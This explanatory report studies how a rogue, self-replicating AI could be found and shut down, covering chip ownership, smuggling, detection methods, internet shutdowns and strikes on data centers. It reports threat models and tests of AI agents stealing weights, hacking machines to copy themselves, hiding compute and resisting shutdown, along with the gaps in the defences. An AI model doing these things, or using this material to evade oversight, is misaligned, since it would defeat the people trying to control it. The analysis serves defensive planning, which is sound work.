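| Small server room with four eight-chip AI servers | Four sets of trillion-parameter weights at 8 bits | 50 or more tokens per second | About 100 large agents |
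| Large data center with 100,000 AI chips | 12,500 sets at 8 bits | 50 or more tokens per second | About 300,000 large agents |

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, one of the biggest, has the computing power of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips and about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity.

A large model could also be split across home computers. If 25 machines each hold one part, every token has to pass through all 25 in turn. At 30 milliseconds per hop over the internet, the network delay alone is 0.75 seconds per token. Petals, a volunteer project that began in 2022, ran a model of 176 billion parameters this way at about one token per second. Sending several tasks through the chain together raises the total output but does not speed up any one task. The chain also breaks whenever a machine goes offline, unless another machine holds the same part.

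A phone can't run a trillion-parameter model, and a home computer can run one only very slowly, but smaller models keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, partly because smaller models come to match older, larger ones. An ability that needs a server room in 2026 might run on a gaming computer a few years later.

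### Where the chips are

The largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. AI compute is concentrated in both ownership and location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* suggest that 72% of the compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10%, including chips made there, went to China.

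These figures support the case for unplugging, since a handful of companies could search or switch off most of the world's supply. But these companies often rent their chips to others, and they may have little idea what a chip is running even if they know exactly where it is. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that customers could rent about 9 million of some 20 million H100-equivalents (one equals the computing power of an Nvidia H100).

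Public data on AI hardware is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a "significant minority" of compute to owners outside its main categories, and Epoch AI's map of large data centers covers less than half of the estimated total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so any register would soon be out of date.

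A seller's records don't show where smuggled chips end up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and news investigations cover almost 300,000. The rest of the estimate depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which the model allows to be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

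An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 13 of them can hold a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, and 660,000 could hold about 50,000 copies of its weights. Most of these chips are presumably doing ordinary work for Chinese companies, and Chinese officials may know where they are even if American officials don't. The chips would be a problem for a shutdown that the United States attempted alone.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying that the chips came from "our customers' customers' customer". Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company and one of the customers under suspicion, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Huang testified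 that Nvidia had no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, but that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections and Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

### Rogue populations, from thought experiment to tests

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in July 2023 to study whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) points out that METR's framework did not require a model to steal its own weights. An agent could copy only its software and keep sending requests to its developer's servers. The developer could then stop every copy by cutting off access to the model.

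METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in November 2024, considered AI agents that had their own weights, through theft or a public release. The agents would earn money, spend it on compute and run more copies of themselves. METR suggested that a modest share of existing business email fraud could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It found no decisive barrier to the agents reaching a population that did the work of thousands or even millions of people, and thought that competent agents could hide most of their computing in small, separate clusters.

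Suppose such a population spends $100 million a year renting chips at $3 an hour each. That pays for about 3,800 chips running all year, or 475 eight-chip servers. At 25 agents per server, they could run nearly 12,000 agents, which is a large criminal enterprise but well short of millions of workers. The agents would also have to succeed at fraud, management and concealment for months without a mistake that exposed them, and no agent in 2024 could do that.

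In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested some of the separate skills that self-replication requires, in work for the UK's AI Security Institute. Their benchmark, RepliBench, has 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, exfiltrating model weights, copying onto new compute and staying there for long periods. The five leading models they tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly.

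In May 2026, Palisade Research reported that models could break into computers, install a working copy of a model and use that copy to spread to the next machine. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives a success rate of 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, against about 5% for Opus 4 a year earlier. The researchers had deliberately made the target machines vulnerable and instructed the models to spread, so the test measured whether models could do this, not whether they would choose to. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen, an open-weight model. The result is strong evidence that this skill is improving quickly, but weak evidence that a closed model could escape from its developer. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts said they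 worried more about criminals using such agents.

METR examined the question again in 2026, in a pilot assessment of agents available that February and March. It concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running against "a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down", as quoted by Futurism. METR also warned that the risk could increase rapidly. The agents that later compromised Hugging Face were newer than the ones METR assessed.

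Once copies of an AI had spread across many organizations, no one would be in charge of shutting them down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends acting before that happens, by limiting how many agents can run and how much they can spend. It acknowledges that companies deploying agents can do little about this risk, because judging when a model is capable enough to replicate is mainly a job for AI developers and safety researchers.

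### How investigators could find a hidden copy

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, call shutting down a rogue AI confined to data centers "relatively technically straightforward". They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is generally more pessimistic about controlling advanced AI. They think shutting down an AI running on personal computers would be much harder, and they are unsure it would be technically possible. Even finding the machines could be "effectively impossible".

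Customer checks are the most direct way to find rented hardware. A cloud company can ask who a customer is, who owns the business and what the chips are for, much as a bank does. Barnett and colleagues would extend such checks to financial services and online job platforms, which an AI could use to earn money or hire people. The checks would make false identities harder to use but would do little about an agent hiding inside a real customer's account, as in Colgan and colleagues' invented example.

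In the United States, these checks are still mostly proposals. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without them the government cannot know how Chinese customers use American compute. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill to control remote access to chips, stalled in the Senate after first passing the House. The House had passed a new version by May 2026, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes resistance from industry and foreign governments.

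Payments give investigators a second trail. At $3 per chip-hour, renting one eight-chip server costs about $210,000 a year, and the money has to come from an account or a digital wallet. A bank might notice a company with no employees that spends all its money on computing. Hijacked servers leave no payment trail, although their owner may notice the unusually heavy use.

An AI copying itself is easiest to detect from network traffic while its weights are being transferred. Sending 1 TB over a 100-megabit connection takes about 22 hours, and a company monitoring its outgoing traffic has a good chance of noticing. Over a 100-gigabit link between data centers, the transfer takes 80 seconds. Afterwards, the copy sends mostly text, which looks like any other encrypted traffic. Investigators can trace a message to an internet address, but the address may lead only to another hijacked computer,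 and each further step requires records from whoever runs that machine.

Electricity use can expose hardware in a building that normally uses little power. A server with eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts around the clock, as much as eight average American homes. That would stand out on a house's meter. In 2021, police near Birmingham, England, raided an industrial unit they took for a cannabis farm, partly because a drone had detected so much heat. They found about 100 computers mining bitcoin on stolen electricity. But a server's 10 kilowatts would not stand out in a factory's electricity use, and in a data center no one could tell from the meter whether a rogue agent or a paying customer was using the power.

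Chip records help to find undeclared hardware. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte investigated reports that one of its 72-chip Nvidia racks was in a Shanghai data center (Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) names the model). The rack's memory could hold about 20 sets of the trillion-parameter weights. Gigabyte traced the rack to a shipment to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). The records showed where the rack was first delivered, but only after somebody had found it elsewhere.

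Comparing countries' trade records can reveal discrepancies, but it doesn't locate particular chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Inspectors can then count the machines at suspicious sites. Barnett and colleagues rate shipment tracking and inspections as ready to use. They give their lowest rating to chips that securely report their own location, and saw no working prototype of one in 2025.

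### The comparison with computer worms

People who doubt that anyone could remove every copy often point to computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine by themselves. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers. It used a flaw that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier, but many owners had not installed the fix. It also guessed weak passwords, spread on USB sticks and blocked infected machines from reaching security companies' websites.

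The Conficker worm checked a changing list of internet addresses for instructions, at first 250 a day and later 50,000. Companies, researchers and internet authorities worked together to register or block those addresses. They largely kept the worm's makers from using it but could not clean the infected computers, which belonged to millions of people in nearly every country. About half a million machines were still infected ten years later.

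An AI would be far easier to notice than the Conficker worm, which ran undetected on old office computers. Conficker took up less than a megabyte, so even the 4-bit version of a trillion-parameter model is more than 500,000 times larger. A large model would fill the memory of almost any machine it reached and keep the fans running, and very few of the computers Conficker infected could have run one at all.

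In other respects the comparison understates the problem. Defenders could study Conficker as a fixed program, predict which addresses it would contact for instructions, and block them, which made it nearly harmless. A capable AI would not need instructions from a maker. It could change its approach when blocked, and a copy that lost contact with the others could still act alone. Small models that run on ordinary computers would have some of a worm's reach and some of this flexibility, which is why the size of a dangerous model matters so much.

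### How much scattered copies could do

Defenders of unplugging can argue that even if some copies escaped, they wouldn't matter much. Copies on home computers would be slow or weak. Copies on good hardware would need money and would mostly depend on five large companies. The rest of the world would have many more chips and could use its own AI systems to hunt for the copies. The copies would also struggle to expand, because nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, which relies on a single company for the most advanced lithography machines.

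Using the dependence on suppliers to halt chip production would limit a rogue population's growth over years, but the chips it already had would keep running. The concentration of ownership is more useful in an emergency, but officials would have to use it to find almost all the chips. If they secured 99% of 20 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 200,000 could still hold about 15,000 sets of trillion-parameter weights. This is an upper limit on what could be hidden, not a forecast, because an AI would have to take those chips from whoever was using them.

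The number of copies that would be dangerous depends on what they are trying to do. Running an economy without people would take an enormous number, plus robots and factories. Breaking into companies and extorting money would take far fewer, since human gangs with a few dozen members already do it. One eight-chip server could run about 25 agents around the clock. If a single copy could do catastrophic damage, searchers would have to find every copy.

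The agents that METR assessed in early 2026 could not have held out against a determined search by their own developer. Such a search is less likely to succeed as models get better at hiding and as useful models get smaller. Searchers also have no good way to find copies of the weights that are not running. A terabyte fits on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum, and a drive kept in a drawer uses no power, sends no traffic and costs nothing to keep.

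## Disconnecting networks and national internet shutdowns

Responders who can't find every machine running a dangerous AI might still be able to cut its connections. Without a network, an AI can't break into distant companies, move money between banks or copy itself to another city.

Cutting the internet connection does not stop a copy that is already running. A server with the weights on its own drives needs electricity and cooling but not the internet, so the copy can keep working on its task and affect anything on the same local network. An agent whose model runs somewhere else is easier to stop this way, because it can do very little without the model.

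Disconnection is better at keeping an AI from spreading than at keeping its copies from talking, because weights are much larger than messages. Suppose responders miss one slow link that carries 1 megabit per second. Sending the 1-terabyte weights of a trillion-parameter model over it takes

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 8 million seconds,

or about 93 days. A 15-gigabyte model, small enough for a good home computer, takes 33 hours. An agent writing 50 tokens per second produces only about 200 bytes of text per second, so the same link could carry everything that 600 such agents wrote. A leaky cut could therefore hold a large model in place while its existing copies went on coordinating.

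### Disconnecting one data center

A single data center is easy to disconnect if its operator is willing to help. Its outside links are mostly fiber-optic cables that enter the building at a few points. Staff can unplug these cables or turn off the routers that connect them to the servers. Unlike a power cut, disconnecting the network does not start the backup generators, so nobody has to wait for the diesel to run out. The chips also keep the data in their working memory, which investigators may want to examine.

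To disconnect a data center, staff have to find every link to the outside. Many data centers keep a separate connection, such as a cellular modem, so that engineers can repair the main network when it fails. A tenant may also have a private line that the building's owner does not control.

An accident at Facebook on October 4, 2021 showed how quickly a company can disconnect itself. During maintenance, one faulty command cut all of its data centers off from one another and from the internet. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went down for about six hours, though the servers still had power. The engineers also lost remote access, and the buildings' security slowed them down when they went to fix the problem in person. A company planning to disconnect an AI would need to arrange beforehand how its staff would get back in.

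### How governments cut off a country

Governments have much more experience cutting off people's internet access than disconnecting machines. Rosson and Anthonio (2026), in *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*, a report for the digital rights group Access Now, counted at least 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. The count includes local cuts and blocks on single platforms, which means that far fewer than 52 countries went completely offline.

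The simplest way to shut down a country's internet is to order providers to stop service. Before Uganda's election in January 2026, the regulator told mobile operators to suspend public internet access at 6 p.m. on January 13. Traffic at the country's internet exchange point fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1, according to Cloudflare's *Shutdowns, power outages, and conflict* (2026).

Providers can also withdraw their routes. The internet consists of many separately run networks, and each one announces to its neighbors which addresses it can reach. If a network withdraws those announcements, routers elsewhere can no longer direct traffic to it. Shortly after midnight on January 28, 2011, during the uprising against President Hosni Mubarak, Egypt's providers withdrew about 3,500 routes within minutes on the government's orders. This made roughly nine in ten Egyptian networks unreachable.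 One provider, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online for three more days.

Iran shut down internet access during protests in November 2019 by withdrawing routes. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026), from IODA, an outage-monitoring project at Georgia Tech, shows that providers disconnected at quite different times. The shutdown was not total, since people inside several networks could still send test results abroad.

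Withdrawing routes cuts off banks and ministries along with protesters, and Iran's later methods were more selective. During the 2022 protests, Iran cut only mobile networks and only at night, for about 100 hours over two weeks, so offices with fixed lines stayed online. In June 2025, during the war with Israel, it left most routes in place and filtered traffic at the border instead. According to Filterwatch (2025), the filters gave false answers to requests for foreign websites, let through only approved services, and inspected the remaining traffic for tools for evading censorship. Traffic fell by about 90%, while a separate domestic network kept local services running.

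Iran filtered traffic again in both of its 2026 shutdowns. The first began on January 8, during mass protests. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) reports that routers abroad still had routes to about 98% of the country's IPv4 addresses (the older and more common kind), but almost no traffic got through. The filtering also took down the domestic network at first, which observers attributed to haste. The second shutdown began on February 28, as the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and kept traffic below 1% of its earlier level for most of three months. Traffic had settled at about 59% of its earlier level by the time Ohlsen reviewed the recovery in *Natural disasters and government interference* (2026).

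Afghanistan's shutdown was less selective. The Taliban had already cut off remote provinces with the stated aim of "preventing immorality", according to Kentik (2025), a network monitoring company. On September 29, 2025, they extended the ban to the whole country. IODA's *Taliban Expands Moral Crackdown In Afghanistan* (2025) shows routes disappearing at the same moment that machines stopped responding.

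| Shutdown | Length | What remained | Main method | Known leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, January–February 2011 | 5 days | About one network in ten | Withdrawn routes | One provider; dial-up calls to foreign numbers |
| Iran, November 2019 | 5 days | Scattered connections | Withdrawn routes | Several networks that still had some access |
| Iran, June 2025 | 4 days | About 10% of traffic | Filtering | Approved users; evasion tools |
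| Afghanistan, September–October 2025 | 2 days | Under 5% of the usual responses | Cut fiber service and lost routes | Satellite links used by aid agencies |
| Iran, January 2026 | 17–20 days | Almost no traffic | Filtering | Approved users; satellite links |
| Iran, February–May 2026 | 86–88 days | Under 1% of traffic | Filtering | Approved and paying users; networks with their own foreign links |

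Estimates of the January 2026 shutdown's length vary because service came back in stages and monitors chose different end dates. For the second shutdown, monitors agree that service began to return on May 26, but some date the start to February 28 and others to March 1.

### Who stayed online

In the longest of these shutdowns, the networks most likely to host an AI were among those that stayed reachable. *Iran's internet has collapsed twice this year. Here's what we measured* (Heywood and Martins, 2026) reports weekly tests of which Iranian addresses replied. By mid-April, replies from the largest fixed-line provider were at 0.3% of their level before the shutdown, while those from a domestic cloud company were at about 103% and those from the state's backbone network at about 116%. The networks that stayed reachable match the groups that officials had decided to keep online. Business owners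 and academics could also pay for access under a scheme named Internet Pro.

*A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that some other networks that seemed to have survived the shutdown were using foreign providers, so their traffic never passed through the state's filtering equipment.

Satellite terminals also bypass a national gateway. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024, and describe forces seizing terminals and jamming signals. Iran's government reportedly targeted Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, during the country's January shutdown (TechRadar, *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns*, 2026). A terminal uploading at 20 megabits per second could send a terabyte of model weights in under five days.

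Responders would also struggle to confirm that a cut had worked. In January, Iran would have appeared to be still online to anyone monitoring only routes. After service returned, a standard scan showed about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines as before, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced most of the 3 million apparent machines to fake replies from a device at Iran's gateway.

### What shutdowns cost

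The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the direct cost of Egypt's five days offline at about $90 million. For Iran, three publications appear to repeat one estimate from the monitoring group NetBlocks. *Why Iran can’t afford to shut down the internet forever* gives it as more than $37 million a day. Fox News (2026) gives $1.56 million an hour from NetBlocks's calculator, which is the same rate. ThePrint's *Iran’s 70-day internet blackout cripples businesses, threatens mass layoffs* (2026) gives a total of over $2.6 billion, which is close to 70 days at that rate.

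Iranian officials and business leaders gave similar estimates. RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* quotes the telecommunications minister's figure of $35 million a day in losses to the core of the digital economy. A chamber of commerce representative estimated direct losses at $30–40 million a day, or up to $80 million including indirect damage.

Even the highest figure is less than a dollar a day for each of Iran's 90 million people, compared with roughly $100 to $250 per person for the 2003 blackout in the United States. Iranians still had electricity and a domestic network, and the digital economy was only 5–6% of the country's output. A richer country that did more of its business online would lose much more.

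Exemptions reduce the harm of a shutdown less than they might seem to. A spokesman for Iran's Guilds Chamber said that an online shop gains little from being connected if its customers are not. Cutting off essential systems is also dangerous. According to CBS News (2025), Afghanistan's shutdown took air traffic control systems offline, halted flights and cut people off from their banks.

### Why some countries are easy to disconnect

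Iran can shut down its internet from a few places because it built the network that way. *The geopolitics behind the routes data travels* (2019) describes private providers as branching off a core of government networks, two of which controlled connections to the rest of the world. *The Politics of Routing* (2016) notes that national policy had required other networks to connect through the state telecom company.

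Many other countries have a weaker form of this concentration. *Quantifying Nations' Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (Gamero-Garrido, Carisimo and colleagues, 2021) identified 34 nations where the operator of a single network could observe international traffic bound for more than 40% of the country's addresses. These networks often belonged to state-owned companies or undersea cable operators. A government that controls such a network could disrupt a large part of the country's traffic, but it would need other companies' help to stop the rest.

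Geography can have the same effect. In June 2026, a reported fiber cut near Saint Lucia took one provider offline for most of a day and reduced the country's internet traffic by about 60%. A large country with many cables and land borders has more connections to shut off.

The United States has no national gateway; its traffic crosses the border through many private networks, and no single agency or company can turn them all off. Most of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States, so the country with the most AI hardware is also one of the hardest to disconnect. Iran and Afghanistan are much easier to cut off but have very little of that hardware. China is between these extremes, with a sizable share of the world's AI chips and a few state-owned carriers that run its international links.

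If a country closed its international gateways but kept its domestic network running, copies of the AI inside the country could still reach each other and any victims there.

### RAND's analysis of a global shutdown

Vermeer's RAND paper of November 2025 examined whether the United States alone could shut down the whole internet at short notice. The paper assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe. It considers a shutdown through the routing system, the domain name system and the physical connections between networks.

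A shutdown through routing would apply Egypt's method to the whole world. The biggest network companies, which carry traffic between continents, would have to withdraw their routes at about the same time. Vermeer thinks most of these companies are probably outside the United States, so the US government would need power over firms it does not regulate. Other networks' monitoring systems might detect the change and automatically reverse it, and a capable AI might find new paths through smaller networks.

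The domain name system is the directory that turns a website's name into the numerical address that computers use. Only twelve organizations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the directory. Nine are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the root servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers save the answers they receive, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after an attempted shutdown.

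A deeper problem is that people need this directory more than software does. An AI could save the numerical addresses it wanted and never look up a name. An accident in May 2026 showed that servers can stay connected when the directory fails. Germany's registry for names ending in .de began issuing faulty security signatures, and many computers that check those signatures rejected every request for a .de site until the registry fixed the problem. Ohlsen reports that the sites seemed to be down, but the fault was in the directory.

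Physical disconnection would be harder to get around, but there is far too much to disconnect. Vermeer cites counts of more than 1,000 internet exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. A few exchange points carry a large share of the traffic. Closing the largest could slow the internet badly, but satellites, domestic links and the private networks of large companies would still carry some traffic. Vermeer concludes that cutting every physical connection in time to help against a rogue AI would be impossible. Even closing all the exchange points would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly every country would have to agree.

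Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), an article on the RAND paper, suggests that killing a rogue AI "might require killing the internet". But Vermeer found that shutting down the internet would at best contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove the remaining copies without using the internet.

The paper also considers nuclear electromagnetic pulses and specialized AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers. Vermeer rates these programs as more likely to work than the other options, but they do not exist yet and people could lose control of them too. They would have to spread over the networks that a shutdown closes, so he suggests releasing them before cutting connections.

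Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably would not stop an AI that had already spread worldwide. He argues that governments and companies should plan together before a crisis, because coordinated local and national measures would probably work better than one country acting alone. Since no good remedy exists, he thinks preventing such a crisis matters most. He deliberately left out local measures such as isolating a data center or cutting its power, though he considers them likely to be critical parts of any overall plan. The paper is therefore strong evidence against relying on a global shutdown, but little evidence against disconnecting a building early.

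### Using a censor's methods against an AI

National shutdowns show that a government with the right network can act quickly and repeatedly. In April 2026, Sudan shut down its internet ten times in eleven days, for about three and a half hours each time, to stop cheating in exams. Iran cut off nearly all internet access for almost three months. But these governments were trying to stop people from communicating, and some of what makes that possible would not apply to an AI.

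Responders to a dangerous AI would have several advantages over a government censoring its citizens. They could disconnect data centers and leave phones and homes online, which would cost less and cause less anger. Most people would presumably cooperate, whereas many Iranians worked hard to get around the filters. A person can evade censorship with a short message, but a large AI could move only by sending its weights, an enormous file, through any connection that remained.

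Leaks matter much more when a shutdown targets an AI instead of the public. A censor has largely succeeded if 99% of people can't post a video, but a single copy of an AI with one working link could keep breaking into companies and could pass instructions to other copies. If a country normally exchanged 5 terabits of data per second with the rest of the world, a 1% leak would still be 50 gigabits per second. An AI using all of that capacity could send a terabyte of model weights abroad in under three minutes.

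Exemptions from a shutdown would also keep online some of the machines an AI could use. Iran kept its cloud providers and universities connected because the economy and the state needed them, and an AI could find good hardware there. Filters usually sort traffic by destination or type, so an AI agent's traffic from inside an approved company might look like an ordinary user's. The filters also run on computers, so an AI that was good at hacking might be able to change their rules.

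A national shutdown order also applies only within that country. Iran's government only needed to control networks in Iran, but copies of an AI in other countries would keep running. If several governments had to act together, the AI could operate from whichever country was slowest to join.

The most awkward difference is how long the shutdown would have to last. A government can restore the internet when the exam is over or the protest has died down. Responders trying to stop an AI would have to find its copies before reconnecting the area, as they would with a regional blackout, and every day of searching would add to the cost and to the pressure to reconnect.

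## Destroying data centers as a last resort

Cutting a data center's power or network usually requires help from its operator or host government. A state that couldn't get that help might destroy the building instead. Two well-known proposals rely on the threat of such an attack. Both are mainly meant to stop people from building a dangerous AI, and neither would do much about one that has already spread.

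### Airstrikes to enforce a treaty

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the biggest clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and limit how much compute anyone could use for training, lowering the limit as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

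Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied that he opposed using nuclear weapons first, and that the nuclear risk came from possible retaliation by the other country. He wanted the members to announce the policy well in advance so that nobody would misjudge them. He also argued that all laws and treaties ultimately rest on force, and that lawful force differs from ordinary violence. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

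The legality of such a strike is doubtful. A treaty normally binds only the countries that join it, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. The United Nations Charter forbids attacking another state except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval, and a training run is hard to call an armed attack. Yudkowsky cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, as a precedent. The Security Council unanimously condemned that strike. Iraq then began a larger and more secret weapons program, and historians still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb.

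### Deterrence through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) starts from rivalry between states, especially the United States and China. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before it produced a system that could dominate everyone else or escape control. If each side expects this, neither should dare to build such a system. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

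Sabotage could begin with secret interference in a training run and escalate to cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks writes that a project in which thousands of AIs do AI research without people could, for example, trigger sabotage. He expects such a project to take months, which would give a rival time to notice and disrupt it.

| | Yudkowsky's treaty | Mutual sabotage |
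|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep everyone from training an AI smarter than people | Keep a rival from dominating through AI, or from losing control of it |
| Trigger | A cluster or training run that breaks a published limit | A project that seems about to upset the balance of power |
| Who decides | An alliance of treaty members | Each state for itself |
| Means | Diplomacy, then an airstrike | Covert sabotage, cyberattack, physical attack, wider threats |
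| Legal position | Clear for members, doubtful for a strike on anyone else | No treaty; a state would have to claim self-defense or act in secret |

### Is the threat believable?

*Refining MAIM* (2025), published by Yudkowsky's own Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the more detailed critiques of mutual sabotage. It tests the idea against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, the step that triggers a response. A state must be unable to get what it wants without crossing that line, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and describe it clearly. The other four concern the threatened state. It must believe that its rival has the means and the will to act, the damage must outweigh what it would gain, and its leaders must take possible losses into account.

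The red line is the weakest part of the proposal, because AI models improve gradually and across many tasks. A project could approach automated research in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack. Models can also gain abilities after training, when developers improve the software around them. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

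AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that rivals can't reliably see each other's progress. Photographs from above can show a large data center, but they reveal little about the model running inside.

Sabotage would also have to do more than slow a project down. Suppose a country trains a model on five equal sites and a rival destroys one. If the work can move to the other four, a six-month run takes

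6 months ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 months.

Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. MIRI's essay also describes war games in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects kept going. These games are a small sample, and players may behave differently from governments.

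*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely ever to be good enough to justify starting a war.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal partly as a prediction that countries that feel threatened would probably turn to sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it. It adds that measures such as better communication could make the result more stable. This fairly answers critics who assume that the alternative is peace, but it does not solve the problem of delay, since states eager to sabotage a project can still fail to stop it.

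MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Both are easier to see than a model's abilities. This change would make mutual sabotage more like Yudkowsky's treaty, and countries would have to give up some benefits of advanced AI.

### The risk of war

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has a further weakness. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike is worth the risk:

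*V*<sub>min</sub> = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) ÷ *π*

*V*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest prize that would justify striking, *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is a fixed cost. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile for a prize of about 12. At a 5% chance, the prize must be at least 1,920, so reliable retaliation discourages attacks.

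According to the paper, there is no such protection in a race to artificial general intelligence, because the loser would be too weak to retaliate. Mutual sabotage is meant to provide the missing threat by having the losing state act before the race ends. But that state would be attacking because of a forecast, which might be wrong.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that adversaries could accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent what they saw as a threat to their sovereignty. That willingness makes the threat of sabotage more believable and more dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two countries could each believe they were ahead. Even unfounded fears of a first strike could make both quicker to attack in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues want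 the United States to work on AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race.

Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), would prepare the country to withstand the arrival of advanced AI instead of trying to control its pace. It recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient. This would discourage foreign attacks, but spare sites and backup systems could also protect a rogue AI.

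### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

The best evidence about destroying data centers comes from Iran's attacks on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. Drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. Reuters called the UAE strike the first known case of military action disrupting a major US technology company's data center, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

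The first strike, on March 1, started a fire. Fire crews turned off the building's power and generators, according to Cyber Security News' *AWS Middle East (UAE) Region Hit by Drone Strikes, 109 Services Disrupted*, so the power loss was partly deliberate. Fortune (2026) reported that water from the firefighting caused more damage.

Cloud companies group their data centers into availability zones, separate sites that can back each other up. The UAE region had three, and the attacks disabled two at the same time. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this made the standard plan of keeping a backup in another zone fail. Banking, payment, ride-hailing and food delivery services failed or slowed down.

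Many of those services were working again within days. The news site EnterpriseAM reported that the apps Careem and Talabat had recovered. It said it had restored its own website by moving to a different AWS region and using its local systems to replace missing data.

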